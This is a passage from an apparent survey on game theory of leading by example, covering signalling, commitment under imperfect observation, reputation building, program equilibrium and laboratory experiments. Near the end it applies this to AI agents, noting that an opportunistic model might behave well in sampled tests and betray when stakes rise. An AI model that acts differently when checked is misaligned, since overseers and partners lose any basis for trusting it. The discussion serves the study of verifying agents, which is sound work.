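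Suppose first that the follower copies every contribution. Ordinary first movers then contribute at 0.75 and 1.5, as they did without the complication, so every first mover contributes at those two values. At m = 0, only a share q does. The expected return after a contribution is

(0 × q + 0.75 + 1.5)/(q + 1 + 1) = 2.25/(2 + q).

A follower who copies does not lose on average as long as this is at least 1, which requires q to be at most 0.25. When q is 0.25, one contribution in nine comes when m is 0, and the follower loses its whole unit by copying. It loses 0.25 in four of the other cases and gains 0.5 in the remaining four, so it breaks even on average.

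Now suppose that the follower ignores contributions. An ordinary first mover then contributes only at 1.5, where it gains without being copied. A contribution is certain at 1.5 and has probability q at each of the other values, so the expected return is

(0.75q + 1.5)/(1 + 2q).

This is below 1 only if q is above 0.4. For any smaller q, a follower who had been ignoring contributions would do better to copy them.

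Between 0.25 and 0.4, neither pattern is stable, so the equilibrium is partly pooling. With m at 0.75, as in the original game, followers copy one time in three, which leaves an ordinary first mover indifferent between contributing and keeping its unit.

The first mover, in turn, has to keep the expected return at exactly 1. If w is the overall chance of a contribution at 0.75, this requires

(0.75w + 1.5)/(q + w + 1) = 1, so w = 2 − 4q.

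At q = 0.3, for example, w is 0.8. Rewarded first movers account for 0.3 of this and ordinary ones for the remaining 0.5. Since ordinary ones make up 0.7 of all first movers, they contribute at 0.75 about 71% of the time.

| Chance of an outside reward | Ordinary first mover at m = 0.75 | Expected return after a contribution | How often followers copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | always contributes | above 1 | always |
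| Between 0.25 and 0.4 | sometimes contributes | 1 | one time in three |
| Above 0.4 | keeps its unit | below 1 | never |

Followers can therefore learn from a first mover whose motive they can't verify, if suspect motives are rare enough. As suspicion grows, the probability that followers respond drops in two steps, from 1 to 1/3 at 0.25 and then to 0 at 0.4. These thresholds depend on the three values of m.

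If ordinary first movers contributed only at 1.5, the follower would tolerate more rewarded ones and would benefit from copying up to q = 0.4. But ordinary first movers also contribute at 0.75 in order to be copied, which makes a contribution a weaker signal and lowers that limit. Once q is above 0.4, if an ordinary first mover could prove it had no outside reward, the follower would copy it again and both players would benefit.

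### When early contributions replace later ones

With many public goods, each additional unit is worth less than the one before. A village that has already raised most of the money for a playground needs the next donor less.

Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, showed that giving in sequence can reduce total giving when everyone knows the value of the good. If Vesterlund's two donors both know that the charity is good, the second donor's best gift is 50 minus half of the first donor's gift. If they give at the same time, each gives 33.3. If the first donor gives first and cannot give again, she does best by giving nothing. The second donor then gives 50, and the total falls from 66.7 to 50. Varian proved more generally that two donors never give more in total in sequence than at the same time, as long as each would spend some of any extra wealth on the public good and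 some on private consumption.

A generous first donor raises the total, but by less than she gives. If she gives 40 out of goodwill, the second donor cuts her own gift from 50 to 30, and the charity receives 70 rather than 50. Varian also analysed a special case in which the amount of the public good that each donor wants does not depend on wealth. In that case, the second donor cuts her gift by as much as the first donor gives. If the second donor wants a total of 50, a first gift of 20 reduces hers to 30, and the charity gains nothing unless the first gift exceeds 50.

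Volunteering to go first is not evidence of enthusiasm for the good in this special case either. Varian found that if the donors bid for the right to move first, the one who values the good less bids more, because going first lets that donor leave the funding to the other, who will contribute more.

Varian's result differs from Hermalin's because Varian assumes that contributions substitute for one another. In the three-worker team, a follower who knows θ works θ/3 whatever the first mover has done, so the first mover's effort can change only what the follower believes. In Varian's model, a larger first gift leaves less for the follower to do. Hidden information does not necessarily outweigh this effect. Vesterlund points out that if contributions in Hermalin's model were substitutes and the first mover could commit to giving only once, a charity would often do better not to announce the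 first gift.

Her own model avoids the problem by letting the first donor give again. A small first gift then no longer commits her to leaving the rest to the second donor, because the second donor knows she may add to it. When the charity's quality is known, the total returns to 66.7, the same as when they give simultaneously, and the need to prove that the charity is good raises it to 71.5. A first mover can therefore encourage others with a gift she cannot withdraw, but she shifts the cost to them if she commits to giving no more.

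Varian's first donor also has to be confident that the second will pay. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) shows that when donors are unsure how much others value the good, early donors are more cautious about leaving the cost to later donors, and giving in sequence may raise the expected total. Followers may also refuse to make up for a first mover who gives too little. Some did so in the experiment reported in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009), although the total was still lower than with simultaneous giving.

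### When followers have information of their own

The first mover's influence in the three-state game depends on followers not knowing m. Suppose some followers do know it, and the first mover cannot tell which. When m is 0.75, informed followers keep their units, so the first mover gains by contributing only if at least a third of followers are uninformed. Otherwise, the first mover also keeps its unit, and the extra cooperation disappears.

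Followers' information can also weaken a first mover when nobody wants to free ride. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2023) models a game in which each player either acts or stays out. The payoff is 0 for staying out and θ + A − 1 for acting, where θ describes how favourable conditions are and A is the share of the other players who act. The first mover knows θ. The followers each have a private estimate of θ, and they see the first mover's choice before choosing at the same time as one another.

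Suppose there are two followers and θ is 0.3. If all three players act, each gets 0.3. If one follower stays out, the first mover and the other follower each lose 0.2, and if both stay out, the first mover loses 0.7. Everyone would like all three to act, but no one wants to act unless both of the others do.

When the followers' estimates are imprecise, each relies mainly on what the first mover did and expects the other followers to do the same. Kyriazis and Lou show that if the estimates are imprecise enough, the efficient outcome is the only one left once players rule out every choice that could not be a best reply. In that outcome, the first mover acts whenever θ is positive, and all the followers then join.

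When the estimates are precise, a follower with a low estimate has reason to think that the other follower's is low too. He may stay out for fear that the other follower will, even though the first mover has acted. A first mover who expects this may stay out herself, although she knows that θ is positive and that everyone would gain from cooperating. The efficient outcome is still possible but no longer the only one, and the model does not predict how often it will occur.

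Kyriazis and Lou reach a similar result when the first mover also has only a noisy estimate of θ. They caution against concluding that followers should be kept uninformed, since a first mover may need to learn from what they know. In their model, the first mover loses influence because followers cannot be sure what the others will do. The followers never question her motive, because her interests match theirs and she cannot withdraw once she has acted.

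## Theory: what happens when the first move is seen imperfectly

The models so far assume that the follower sees exactly what the first mover did. Followers often have only a report of it, such as a donor list or a newspaper story, and reports contain errors. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even a slight chance of the follower misreading the act eliminates the first mover's advantage. Economists have since argued about how much that result depends on his assumptions.

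### Bagwell's example

Two players each choose S or C, which are output levels from two standard models of competing firms. S is the output that a Stackelberg leader commits to, and C is the output that firms choose in Cournot's model, where neither sees the other's decision first. Each cell gives the first mover's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
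| First mover plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| First mover plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the first mover earns 1 more from C than from S. The follower does better by matching the first move, earning 2 instead of 1 after S and 4 instead of 3 after C. If neither sees the other's choice, both play C and each earns 4. If the follower sees the first move perfectly, the first mover plays S and the follower matches it. The first mover then earns 5 and the follower earns 2, so in this game the first mover gains at the follower's expense.

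Now suppose the follower sees the wrong act 1% of the time. Bagwell concentrated on equilibria in pure strategies, in which nobody randomises. In such an equilibrium, the follower correctly anticipates the first mover's choice before looking. If it expects C and sees S, it concludes that it has seen an error and plays C anyway. The first mover would therefore earn only 3 by playing S, which is less than it earns by playing C.

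Full commitment also fails, because a follower certain that the first mover would play S would dismiss a sighting of C as an error and play S. The first mover could then switch to C and earn 6. Even if the error rate is one in a million, the only pure equilibrium is for both to play C, as if the follower had seen nothing.

A cooperative first move has the same problem. In the two-player contribution game, a conditional cooperator who was certain that the first mover had kept its unit would dismiss any report that it had contributed.

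### An equilibrium close to full commitment

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. When observation errors are rare, his game also has a mixed equilibrium close to full commitment.

At 99% accuracy, the first mover plays S 99% of the time in this equilibrium. Of every 10,000 first movers, 9,900 play S and 100 play C. Followers mistake 99 of the S players for C players and correctly identify 99 of the C players. A follower that sees C is therefore equally likely to be facing an S player or a C player, and it is indifferent between its own two choices. A follower that sees S is almost certainly facing an S player, so it plays S.

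Let ε be the error rate and y the probability that a follower plays S after seeing C. The first mover gives up 1 by choosing S over C, and it gains 2 whenever this moves the follower from C to S. It is willing to randomise only if playing S raises the follower's chance of playing S by exactly one half:

(1 − 2ε)(1 − y) = 1/2, so y = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

The first mover's average payoff is then 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε).

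| Accuracy | How often the first mover plays S | How often the follower plays S after seeing C | First mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 95% | 95% | 44% | 4.94 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 80% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed every equilibrium of the example and found that this one exists as long as the follower's view is at least 75% accurate. At 75%, the follower matches whatever it sees, and the first mover still earns 4.5. Below 75%, even a follower that always matched would not respond strongly enough to make S worthwhile, so the first mover's payoff drops to 4.

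At 99% accuracy, there are three equilibria: Bagwell's pure one, the one close to full commitment, and a mixed one in which the first mover plays S only 1% of the time and earns about 4.01. Game theory alone doesn't settle which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria that selects the one close to full commitment, but Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag found in 2000 that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they examined led to both players choosing C.

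Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) studied games with several first movers and followers in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. They showed that slight noise in observing the first moves can eliminate some pure equilibria that exist under perfect observation. But for almost all payoffs, at least one outcome possible under perfect observation has a close counterpart when the noise is small.

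### When followers must pay to look

A follower may be able to see the first mover's act perfectly, but only by spending time or money. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the first mover will do, so it has no reason to look. The first mover expects this and behaves as if nobody could see the act.

When there are only two acts to choose from, a mixed equilibrium can again preserve the first mover's advantage. Suppose that looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.05 in Bagwell's game. In one equilibrium, the first mover plays S 95% of the time, and the follower looks half of the time and otherwise plays S. Looking helps the follower only in the 5% of cases where the first mover played C. The follower gains 1 in those cases, so its average gain is 0.05, which exactly offsets the reduction. The first mover earns 5 from playing S. If it plays C, it earns 4 when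 the follower looks and 6 when it doesn't, which also averages 5. If looking reduced the follower's payoff by more, the first mover would be less reliable, since it would have to play C more often to give the follower a reason to look.

This equilibrium disappears in many games where the first mover can choose any amount, such as a level of output, because the first mover then has a single best choice and no reason to randomise. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games of this kind, if the follower must pay a small cost to see the first move, both players get the same payoffs as if it were invisible. They also found that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. In quantal-response equilibrium, for example, players make mistakes, though less often when the mistakes would reduce their payoffs more, so a follower has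 some reason to check what the first mover did.

The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can pay to observe. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) compared rivals who can observe the first mover's effort with rivals who can observe how effective that effort was. Any cost of observing effort destroys the value of commitment, but commitment keeps its value if the cost of observing effectiveness is small. A rival who correctly predicts the effort may still not know how well it worked, so it can learn something by looking.

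Commitment can survive imperfect observation when followers receive the information whether they want it or not. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, analysed a game in which the follower sees the first move perfectly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. Applied to Bagwell's payoffs, their method implies that the first mover can commit fully, without randomising, if the follower sees the move at least half of the time. A report that reaches every follower but is only 99% accurate cannot support that pure equilibrium.

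### A first mover with a hidden type

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer attribute the results of both Bagwell and Morgan and Várdy to the assumption that the follower has no doubt about what the first mover will do. They consider this unrealistic because a follower will usually have some doubt about the first mover's preferences, beliefs or rationality.

Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, added this doubt to the model by giving the first mover a hidden type, such as a firm's production costs, that does not directly affect what the follower earns. If different types choose different acts, the follower cannot predict the act even when it knows every type's strategy, so it uses what it observes. Maggi found that when the noise is small, every equilibrium outcome is close to the one under perfect observation, except that a range of types may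 choose the same act. If all types did so, the follower would again know the act in advance and learn nothing by looking.

A small change to Bagwell's game, simpler than Maggi's model, shows why the hidden type matters so much. Suppose 2% of first movers prefer S whatever the follower does, and the other 98% play C. Of every 10,000 first movers, 200 play S. At 99% accuracy, followers correctly see S in 198 of those cases and mistakenly see it in 98 of the other 9,800. When followers see S, they are now usually right, so they respond with S. An ordinary first mover would then earn 4.98 by playing S and only 4.02 by playing C, so always playing C is no longer an equilibrium for ordinary first movers. In the only remaining equilibrium, first movers as a whole play S 99% of the time. The follower doesn't need to know which first movers prefer S, because its payoff depends only on what each player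 does.

When the follower cares about the type, a small error rate is also less damaging than in Bagwell's example. The follower cannot dismiss a report of action as an error, because it doesn't know which type it is facing. In the earlier signalling game with costs of 2 and 6, only cooperative first movers acted. Half of the first movers in that game are cooperative, so if reports are 99% accurate, a first mover reported to have acted is cooperative with probability 0.99. If reports have accuracy a, a cooperative first mover earns 3a − 2 by acting and 3(1 − a) by not acting, since an error would sometimes earn it trust anyway. It therefore acts if a is at least 5/6.

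### A laboratory test

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with students in Berlin. Their payoffs, in German marks, led to the same equilibrium probabilities as his. Each first mover wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the report on the outside was true. The follower read the report and made a choice before opening the envelope. Players kept their roles but met a new partner each round.

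The experimenters assigned 40 students to each of three accuracy levels, 100%, 99% and 90%, for five rounds. Another 22 students played ten rounds at 90%.

| Accuracy | Rounds | First movers choosing S in the first round | First movers choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

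At 90% accuracy, most first movers began with C, as Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts. With experience, most switched to S, and 9 of 11 chose it in each of the last three rounds of the longer session. The last-round fall from 19 at 99% accuracy to 14 at 100% is not good evidence that noise helps, because Huck and Müller thought that students with perfect information had become bored and started to vary their choices.

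First movers had good reason to switch, because followers usually believed the reports. In the noisy sessions, followers answered a report of S with C less than 8% of the time, although in the pure equilibrium they would always do so. With perfect information, they answered S with C about 10% of the time.

Huck and Müller took the results as tentative support for the mixed equilibrium close to full commitment. First movers' choices in the last round were consistent with it, but there were few reports of C to test followers' choices. Over all rounds of the noisy sessions, their tables show that followers answered a report of C with S in 14 of 102 cases (about 14%), much less often than the 49% or 37.5% that the equilibrium requires. Most followers seem to have believed the report. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four levels of signal quality and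 also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

These followers received the report free and learned the first mover's actual move after every round, so they could see that reports were usually right. In a 2004 experiment by Morgan and Várdy, followers had to pay to see the move. The first mover's advantage survived when looking was cheap but disappeared when it was expensive.

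### What a record of past acts needs

The same conditions apply to any record that followers might consult, from a credit file to a log of other agents' actions that an AI agent reads before choosing its own. The contribution game with m = 0.75, where a contribution must raise the follower's chance of contributing by at least one third to pay off, shows how they combine. Let k again be the share of conditional cooperators among the followers, r the share of these who consult the record and believe it, and a the probability that the record is accurate. Followers who don't consult it do the same whatever the first mover did. The first mover then needs

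k × r × (2a − 1) ≥ 1/3.

If 60% of followers are conditional cooperators and all of them consult the record, the record must be at least 78% accurate. If only 80% of them consult it, the required accuracy rises to about 85%. If only half consult it, even a perfect record is not enough.

Easy access to the record matters because it affects r. Followers have the least reason to check a first mover they already consider reliable, so it may be able to stop cooperating without their noticing. Automatic delivery of the record to followers avoids this problem, provided they read it and the first mover knows they do.

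## Theory: cooperation that does not depend on knowing the motive

A follower can sometimes cooperate safely with a first mover whose motive it never learns. If the two keep meeting, even an opportunistic first mover has something to lose by betraying the follower. If the first mover binds itself, its motive no longer affects what it does.

### A long game with a small doubt

Repetition alone does not lead two players to cooperate if they know that both are selfish and which round is the last. In a repeated contribution game, they keep their units in the last round and, by backward induction, in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

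Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about one player can break this chain. Their players, Row and Column, choose simultaneously in each round and then see each other's choice. The contribution game with m = 0.75 fits their model. If each player's payoff is set to 0 when both keep their units and 1 when both contribute, a player that exploits a contributor gets 1.5 and the contributor gets −0.5.

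Column thinks there is a small chance q that Row plays tit-for-tat, contributing in the first round and then copying Column's previous move. Otherwise, Row is an opportunist. If Row ever keeps its unit when tit-for-tat would have contributed, it reveals that it is an opportunist, and both players keep their units from then on. Betrayal therefore earns Row at most 1.5 in that round and nothing afterwards.

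Column can contribute until Row first betrays it. With n rounds left, this earns Column n if Row plays tit-for-tat and loses it at most 0.5 otherwise. If Column believes Row plays tit-for-tat with probability q, it can therefore expect at least qn − 0.5. An opportunist that imitates tit-for-tat never ends up more than 2 behind Column, so it also gains from a long game. If q is 10% and 100 rounds are left, the argument of Kreps and colleagues implies that imitation earns Row at least 6.3, while betrayal earns it at most 1.5.

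Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 5/q + 2 rounds remain. This threshold is 52 rounds when q is 10% and 502 when q is 1%, however long the game is. In a game of 1,000 rounds with q at 10%, an opportunist therefore behaves like a cooperative type for at least the first 948. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer.

Column learns nothing about Row's type during those rounds because both types act alike. Its estimate is still 10% after 948 rounds of good conduct. Column can cooperate anyway, since an opportunist does not want to reveal itself while many rounds remain.

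Cooperation can arise even if Column knows that Row is an opportunist, as long as Row is not sure that Column knows. Row still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because it also gains from the cooperation.

Some kinds of doubt are not enough to produce cooperation. Suppose Row might enjoy mutual cooperation, while Column is known to be selfish. Column will keep its unit in the last round, so Row has no cooperation to enjoy and keeps its unit too. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Kreps and colleagues found that with this kind of doubt, cooperation requires each player to be uncertain about the other's payoffs. Even then, there are equilibria without lasting cooperation.

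Uncertainty about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible with a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory and found it seemed to predict behaviour well.

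### Building credit and spending it

In the game above, the stakes are the same in every round, so an opportunist waits until near the end to betray its partner. When the stakes vary, it may do better to wait for a valuable opportunity. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second agent becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or performing useful services, and an opportunist may later exploit that reputation.

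Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, describe two of Sobel's models. In one, chance determines the stakes in each round. In the other, a lender chooses the size of each loan, which gradually grows, and the borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in the usual equilibrium of such models an agent first builds trust and later destroys it by exploiting it.

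A two-round example shows why the order of the stakes matters. Cooperating earns the first mover 1 per unit of stake, while betraying the follower earns it 2 but ends the follower's trust. A cooperative first mover never betrays the follower. An opportunist may betray it in the first round, and will betray it in the second if the follower still trusts it.

| Stakes | Betray at once | Cooperate, then betray |
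|---|---|---|
| 1, then 10 | 2 | 1 + 20 = 21 |
| 5, then 5 | 10 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| 10, then 1 | 20 | 10 + 2 = 12 |

If the stakes are 1 and then 10, an opportunist that expects the follower's trust to continue cooperates in the first round, so the follower can't tell it from a cooperative first mover. If the stakes are 10 and then 1, the opportunist betrays the follower immediately, so a first mover that cooperates in the first round must be cooperative. But the follower has to risk 10 to learn this, and can then use it only for a stake of 1. In general, an opportunist waits until the second round to betray the follower whenever the second stake is more than half of the first.

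A cautious follower would not trust a first mover automatically. Suppose half of first movers are opportunists, and the follower gains 1 per unit of stake from cooperation and loses 2 from betrayal. As in the earlier signalling game, it needs to be two-thirds sure that the first mover is cooperative. If the stake is 1 in the first round and 10 in the second, the equilibrium is partly pooling. Half of the opportunists cooperate in the first round, so seeing cooperation raises the follower's estimate to exactly two-thirds. The follower then trusts only 5% of the first movers that cooperated. This rate makes an opportunist indifferent between betraying in the first round, which earns 2, and waiting until the second, which earns an expected 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.

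Raising the second stake to 20 would halve this percentage, but the follower would still entrust an average of half a unit to a well-behaved first mover in the second round. An opportunist gives up one unit by cooperating in the first round, and the size of that sacrifice limits how much the follower can entrust later.

### Starting small

Low early stakes protect a follower from opportunists that betray it early. Joel Watson developed the argument for starting small in *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), which models two partners who jointly set the stakes, each unsure whether the other is a good type or an opportunist. The stakes generally grow over time, and good types can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

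Hua and Watson call an agent good if it would gain more from lasting cooperation than from a single betrayal, so a good agent in this kind of model does not have to be generous. A bad agent must eventually betray its partner, for example because it is impatient.

Suppose the rounds continue indefinitely, with the same payoffs per unit of stake as before, and an opportunist values a payoff in the next round at 40% of the same payoff now. At a constant stake of 1, cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 to it, and betraying immediately is worth 2. But if the stakes double each round, it can earn 1 now and betray the follower at a stake of 2 in the next round, which is worth 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6. It gains nothing by waiting if the stakes grow by no more than 25% a round.

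Suppose that only 10% of first movers are good, and that the follower can stake at most 10 and values each round at 90% of the one before. If the follower stakes 10 from the start, it expects to lose 17 in the first round and gain 9 later, so it would refuse to begin. If it starts at 1 and raises the stakes by 25% a round up to 10, it expects to lose 1.7 in the first round and gain about 5.2 later. Starting small can therefore make cooperation possible even when most first movers are opportunists.

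But the follower would also have to stick to its schedule. Once the opportunists have revealed themselves in the first round, the follower would want to raise the stake to 10 immediately. An opportunist that expected this would cooperate in the first round, since betraying the follower one round later would be worth 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9. Starting lower reduces the follower's losses from early betrayal, but raising the stakes faster gives opportunists more reason to wait, so the follower learns less from good conduct.

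Hua and Watson study a principal who can revise her plan as she learns about an agent who could be any of many types. The stakes still start small and gradually rise to their maximum, and different bad types may betray her at different times. Cooperation with good types remains possible whatever the mix of types. These results assume that the principal sees every betrayal and can end the relationship afterwards.

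A first move that risks too little can also fail to build trust. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) analysed a two-round prisoner's dilemma between players who differ in their willingness to cooperate. The total stakes were fixed, but the split between the rounds varied. Moving some of the stakes to the second round made cooperating in the first less risky and more useful for winning trust. If almost everything depended on the second round, however, a cooperative first move risked so little that it became cheap talk. The players earned most when the second stake was 1.5 to 2 times the first.

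In a later experiment, *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) let the players propose the split themselves. A computer chose one of the two proposals at random without telling the players whose it was. Players moved towards the split that maximised joint earnings, with about 60% of the stakes in the second round. They also earned more than players did when the experimenters set similar stakes. The paper suggests that the proposal itself may have conveyed information, but leaves the question open.

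### Conditional commitments

Repeated interaction gives an opportunist a reason to behave well for a while. A binding commitment can protect the follower even in a single encounter, provided it makes the first mover's action depend on the follower's.

In the contribution game, a selfish follower keeps its unit after an unconditional contribution. The first mover can instead bind itself to contribute if the follower contributes and to keep its unit otherwise. The follower then earns 1.5 by contributing and 1 by keeping its unit, so it contributes. The first mover also earns 1.5 instead of 1, so an opportunist would make the same commitment as a generous first mover. The commitment therefore does not reveal the first mover's motive, but a follower that cares only about its own payoff does not need to know it.

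The follower does need to know that someone will enforce the commitment. After seeing the follower contribute, an opportunistic first mover would prefer to keep its own unit and earn 1.75. An escrow agent could prevent this by holding the first mover's unit and returning it only if the follower does not contribute. The follower then has to check that the deposit exists, and the agent has to see whether the follower contributes.

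If an opportunist can sometimes escape the commitment, the follower's choice depends on e, the chance that the escrow agent enforces it. The follower earns 1.5 from contributing if the commitment is enforced and 0.75 otherwise, so contributing is worthwhile when e is at least one-third. This is the same threshold that applied to the chance of meeting a cooperative partner. A commitment also covers only the acts it specifies, so an opportunist may still exploit the follower in other ways.

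Another problem arises when each player commits only to contributing if the other does. These promises are consistent with both players contributing and with both keeping their units. To settle the outcome, the players need a procedure that determines what each will do when its choice depends on the other's.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed such a procedure in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a computer program that receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses a move. For example, a program can contribute if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise keep its unit.

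If both players submit this program, each program finds a match and contributes, and each player earns 1.5. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program keeps its unit, so the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, even if both are selfish and play only once. Two programs that always keep their units are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

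*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general result, that programs whose actions depend on each other's code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Sustaining this range of outcomes normally requires repeated play.

Cooperation that depends on an exact text match is fragile. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the programs no longer match and both players keep their units, even though the programs are otherwise equivalent. Two players who had never communicated would also be unlikely to write identical text.

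One fix is to have a program search for a proof of what the other will do. FairBot, which Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, contributes only if it can prove that the other program will contribute when facing it. Two FairBots contribute when they face each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

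Let P be the statement that both FairBots contribute. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find that the other contributes and would contribute too, so P would be true. The formal system can itself prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so both FairBots find the proof and contribute. This works even if different people wrote the programs in different ways. But no general method can determine what every possible program will do, so FairBot may fail to prove that a cooperative program will contribute.

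Another repair uses simulation instead of proof. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that contributes outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one contributes outright. Every program above it in the chain copies that contribution, so both players contribute. At ε = 0.05, the chain has about 20 steps on average.

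A player that contributes raises this program's chance of contributing by 1 − ε. In the contribution game with m = 0.75, contributing is worthwhile when this increase is at least one-third, so ε can be as high as two-thirds. A smaller ε reduces what a program that always keeps its unit can gain, but makes the simulations longer.

Lin and colleagues take a third approach, using a large language model to interpret the other agent's code. The model writes a program in response, then revises it based on the payoffs and whether the code runs. This is less sensitive to wording than requiring an exact match, but the model may misread the code. The method solved several coordination games and a grid task in which agents gathered food together. Agents in such tasks have little reason to betray each other, so these results do not show that the method would protect an agent from a program written to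 mislead it.

### Disclosing private information conditionally

The programs above choose moves in a game whose payoffs both players know. Agents may also fail to cooperate because each has private information that the other could use against it. For example, two firms considering a joint project may each need to know the other's costs to agree on how to divide the work fairly, but a firm that reveals its costs first gives the other an advantage in bargaining.

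In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let agents make disclosure part of the commitment. In the firms' case, each firm could submit a program that reveals the firm's costs only if the other firm's program will also reveal costs and use the information as agreed. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, these commitments can support outcomes that are efficient given everyone's private information, without a mediator. They also showed how to implement the commitments with programs that read each other's code.

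Conditional disclosure works only if the other agent can verify the information disclosed. A firm can support a claim about its costs with audited accounts, but a first mover has no comparable document for its motive. Conditional disclosure can remove the first mover's fear that the other side will exploit what it reveals, but it cannot make a claim about motive verifiable.

### Checking which code will run

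In program equilibrium, the follower reads the first mover's program instead of judging its motive. The follower has to know that the program it read is the one that will run, that nobody will change it afterwards, and that the program's output determines what the first mover does. Otherwise, an opportunist could show a cooperative program and run a different one.

Specialised hardware offers a partial answer. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains that it can produce a cryptographic proof that a specific program is running inside it. The paper reports that this protection slows AI models on Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. However, researchers have extracted protected information from such hardware by observing its timing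 and memory use. Schlegel and Sun also warn that commitments based on code are harder to rely on when others cannot fully inspect the code or when someone can change it afterwards.

For an LLM agent, the hardware can confirm a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The follower then knows which model is running but not what it will do, because the weights, unlike the short programs above, do not contain a readable rule such as "contribute if the other agent contributes". Lin and colleagues call the weights opaque and argue that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation and has no clear meaning. They give this as a reason for using readable code but do not test it.

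Even two agents with identical weights can act differently if they have different instructions or have seen different events. A follower could run a copy of the first mover's model instead of trying to read it. To predict the first mover's next act, the copy would need the same instructions, history and information from outside tools, and it might still answer differently on different runs. Testing the copy in a sample of situations would be an imperfect check, like the audit in the signalling game, because an opportunist might behave well in the sample and betray the follower when the stakes were higher.

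A first mover can avoid some of these difficulties by letting a short, readable program control the act that matters, such as releasing a payment. The language model may write the program, but the program alone then controls the payment. The follower has to verify the program and its control over the money, and does not need to inspect the model's weights. But if the model can still move the money another way, the follower is again relying on the model's motive.

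## Laboratory experiments on leading by example

Followers may copy a first mover's contribution because it suggests that contributing pays or because they want to return a favour. Comparing visible with hidden first moves cannot by itself separate these explanations, so Potters and colleagues also varied whether followers knew the return on a contribution. If followers copied mainly to return a favour, seeing the first move should affect their contributions about as much whether or not they knew the return.

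### Hidden and known returns

The 192 participants were undergraduates at the University of Nottingham, 48 in each of four treatments. Each played 18 rounds as either a first mover or a follower, with randomly chosen partners and never the same one twice in a row. A player who kept their unit earned 40 pence. A contributed unit paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability. These amounts correspond to the three values of m in the three-state model (0, 0.75 and 1.5). First movers always knew which value applied.

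| Followers know m | Followers see the first move | First movers contributing at m = 0.75 | Followers contributing at m = 0.75 | Contributions per session, out of 216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15% | 29% | 76.75 |
| No | Yes | 75% | 64% | 117.25 |
| Yes | No | 16% | 27% | 86.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 27% | 9% | 80.75 |

When followers did not know the return, showing them the first move raised total contributions by about half. Contributions were higher in each of the four sessions with visible first moves than in any of the four without.

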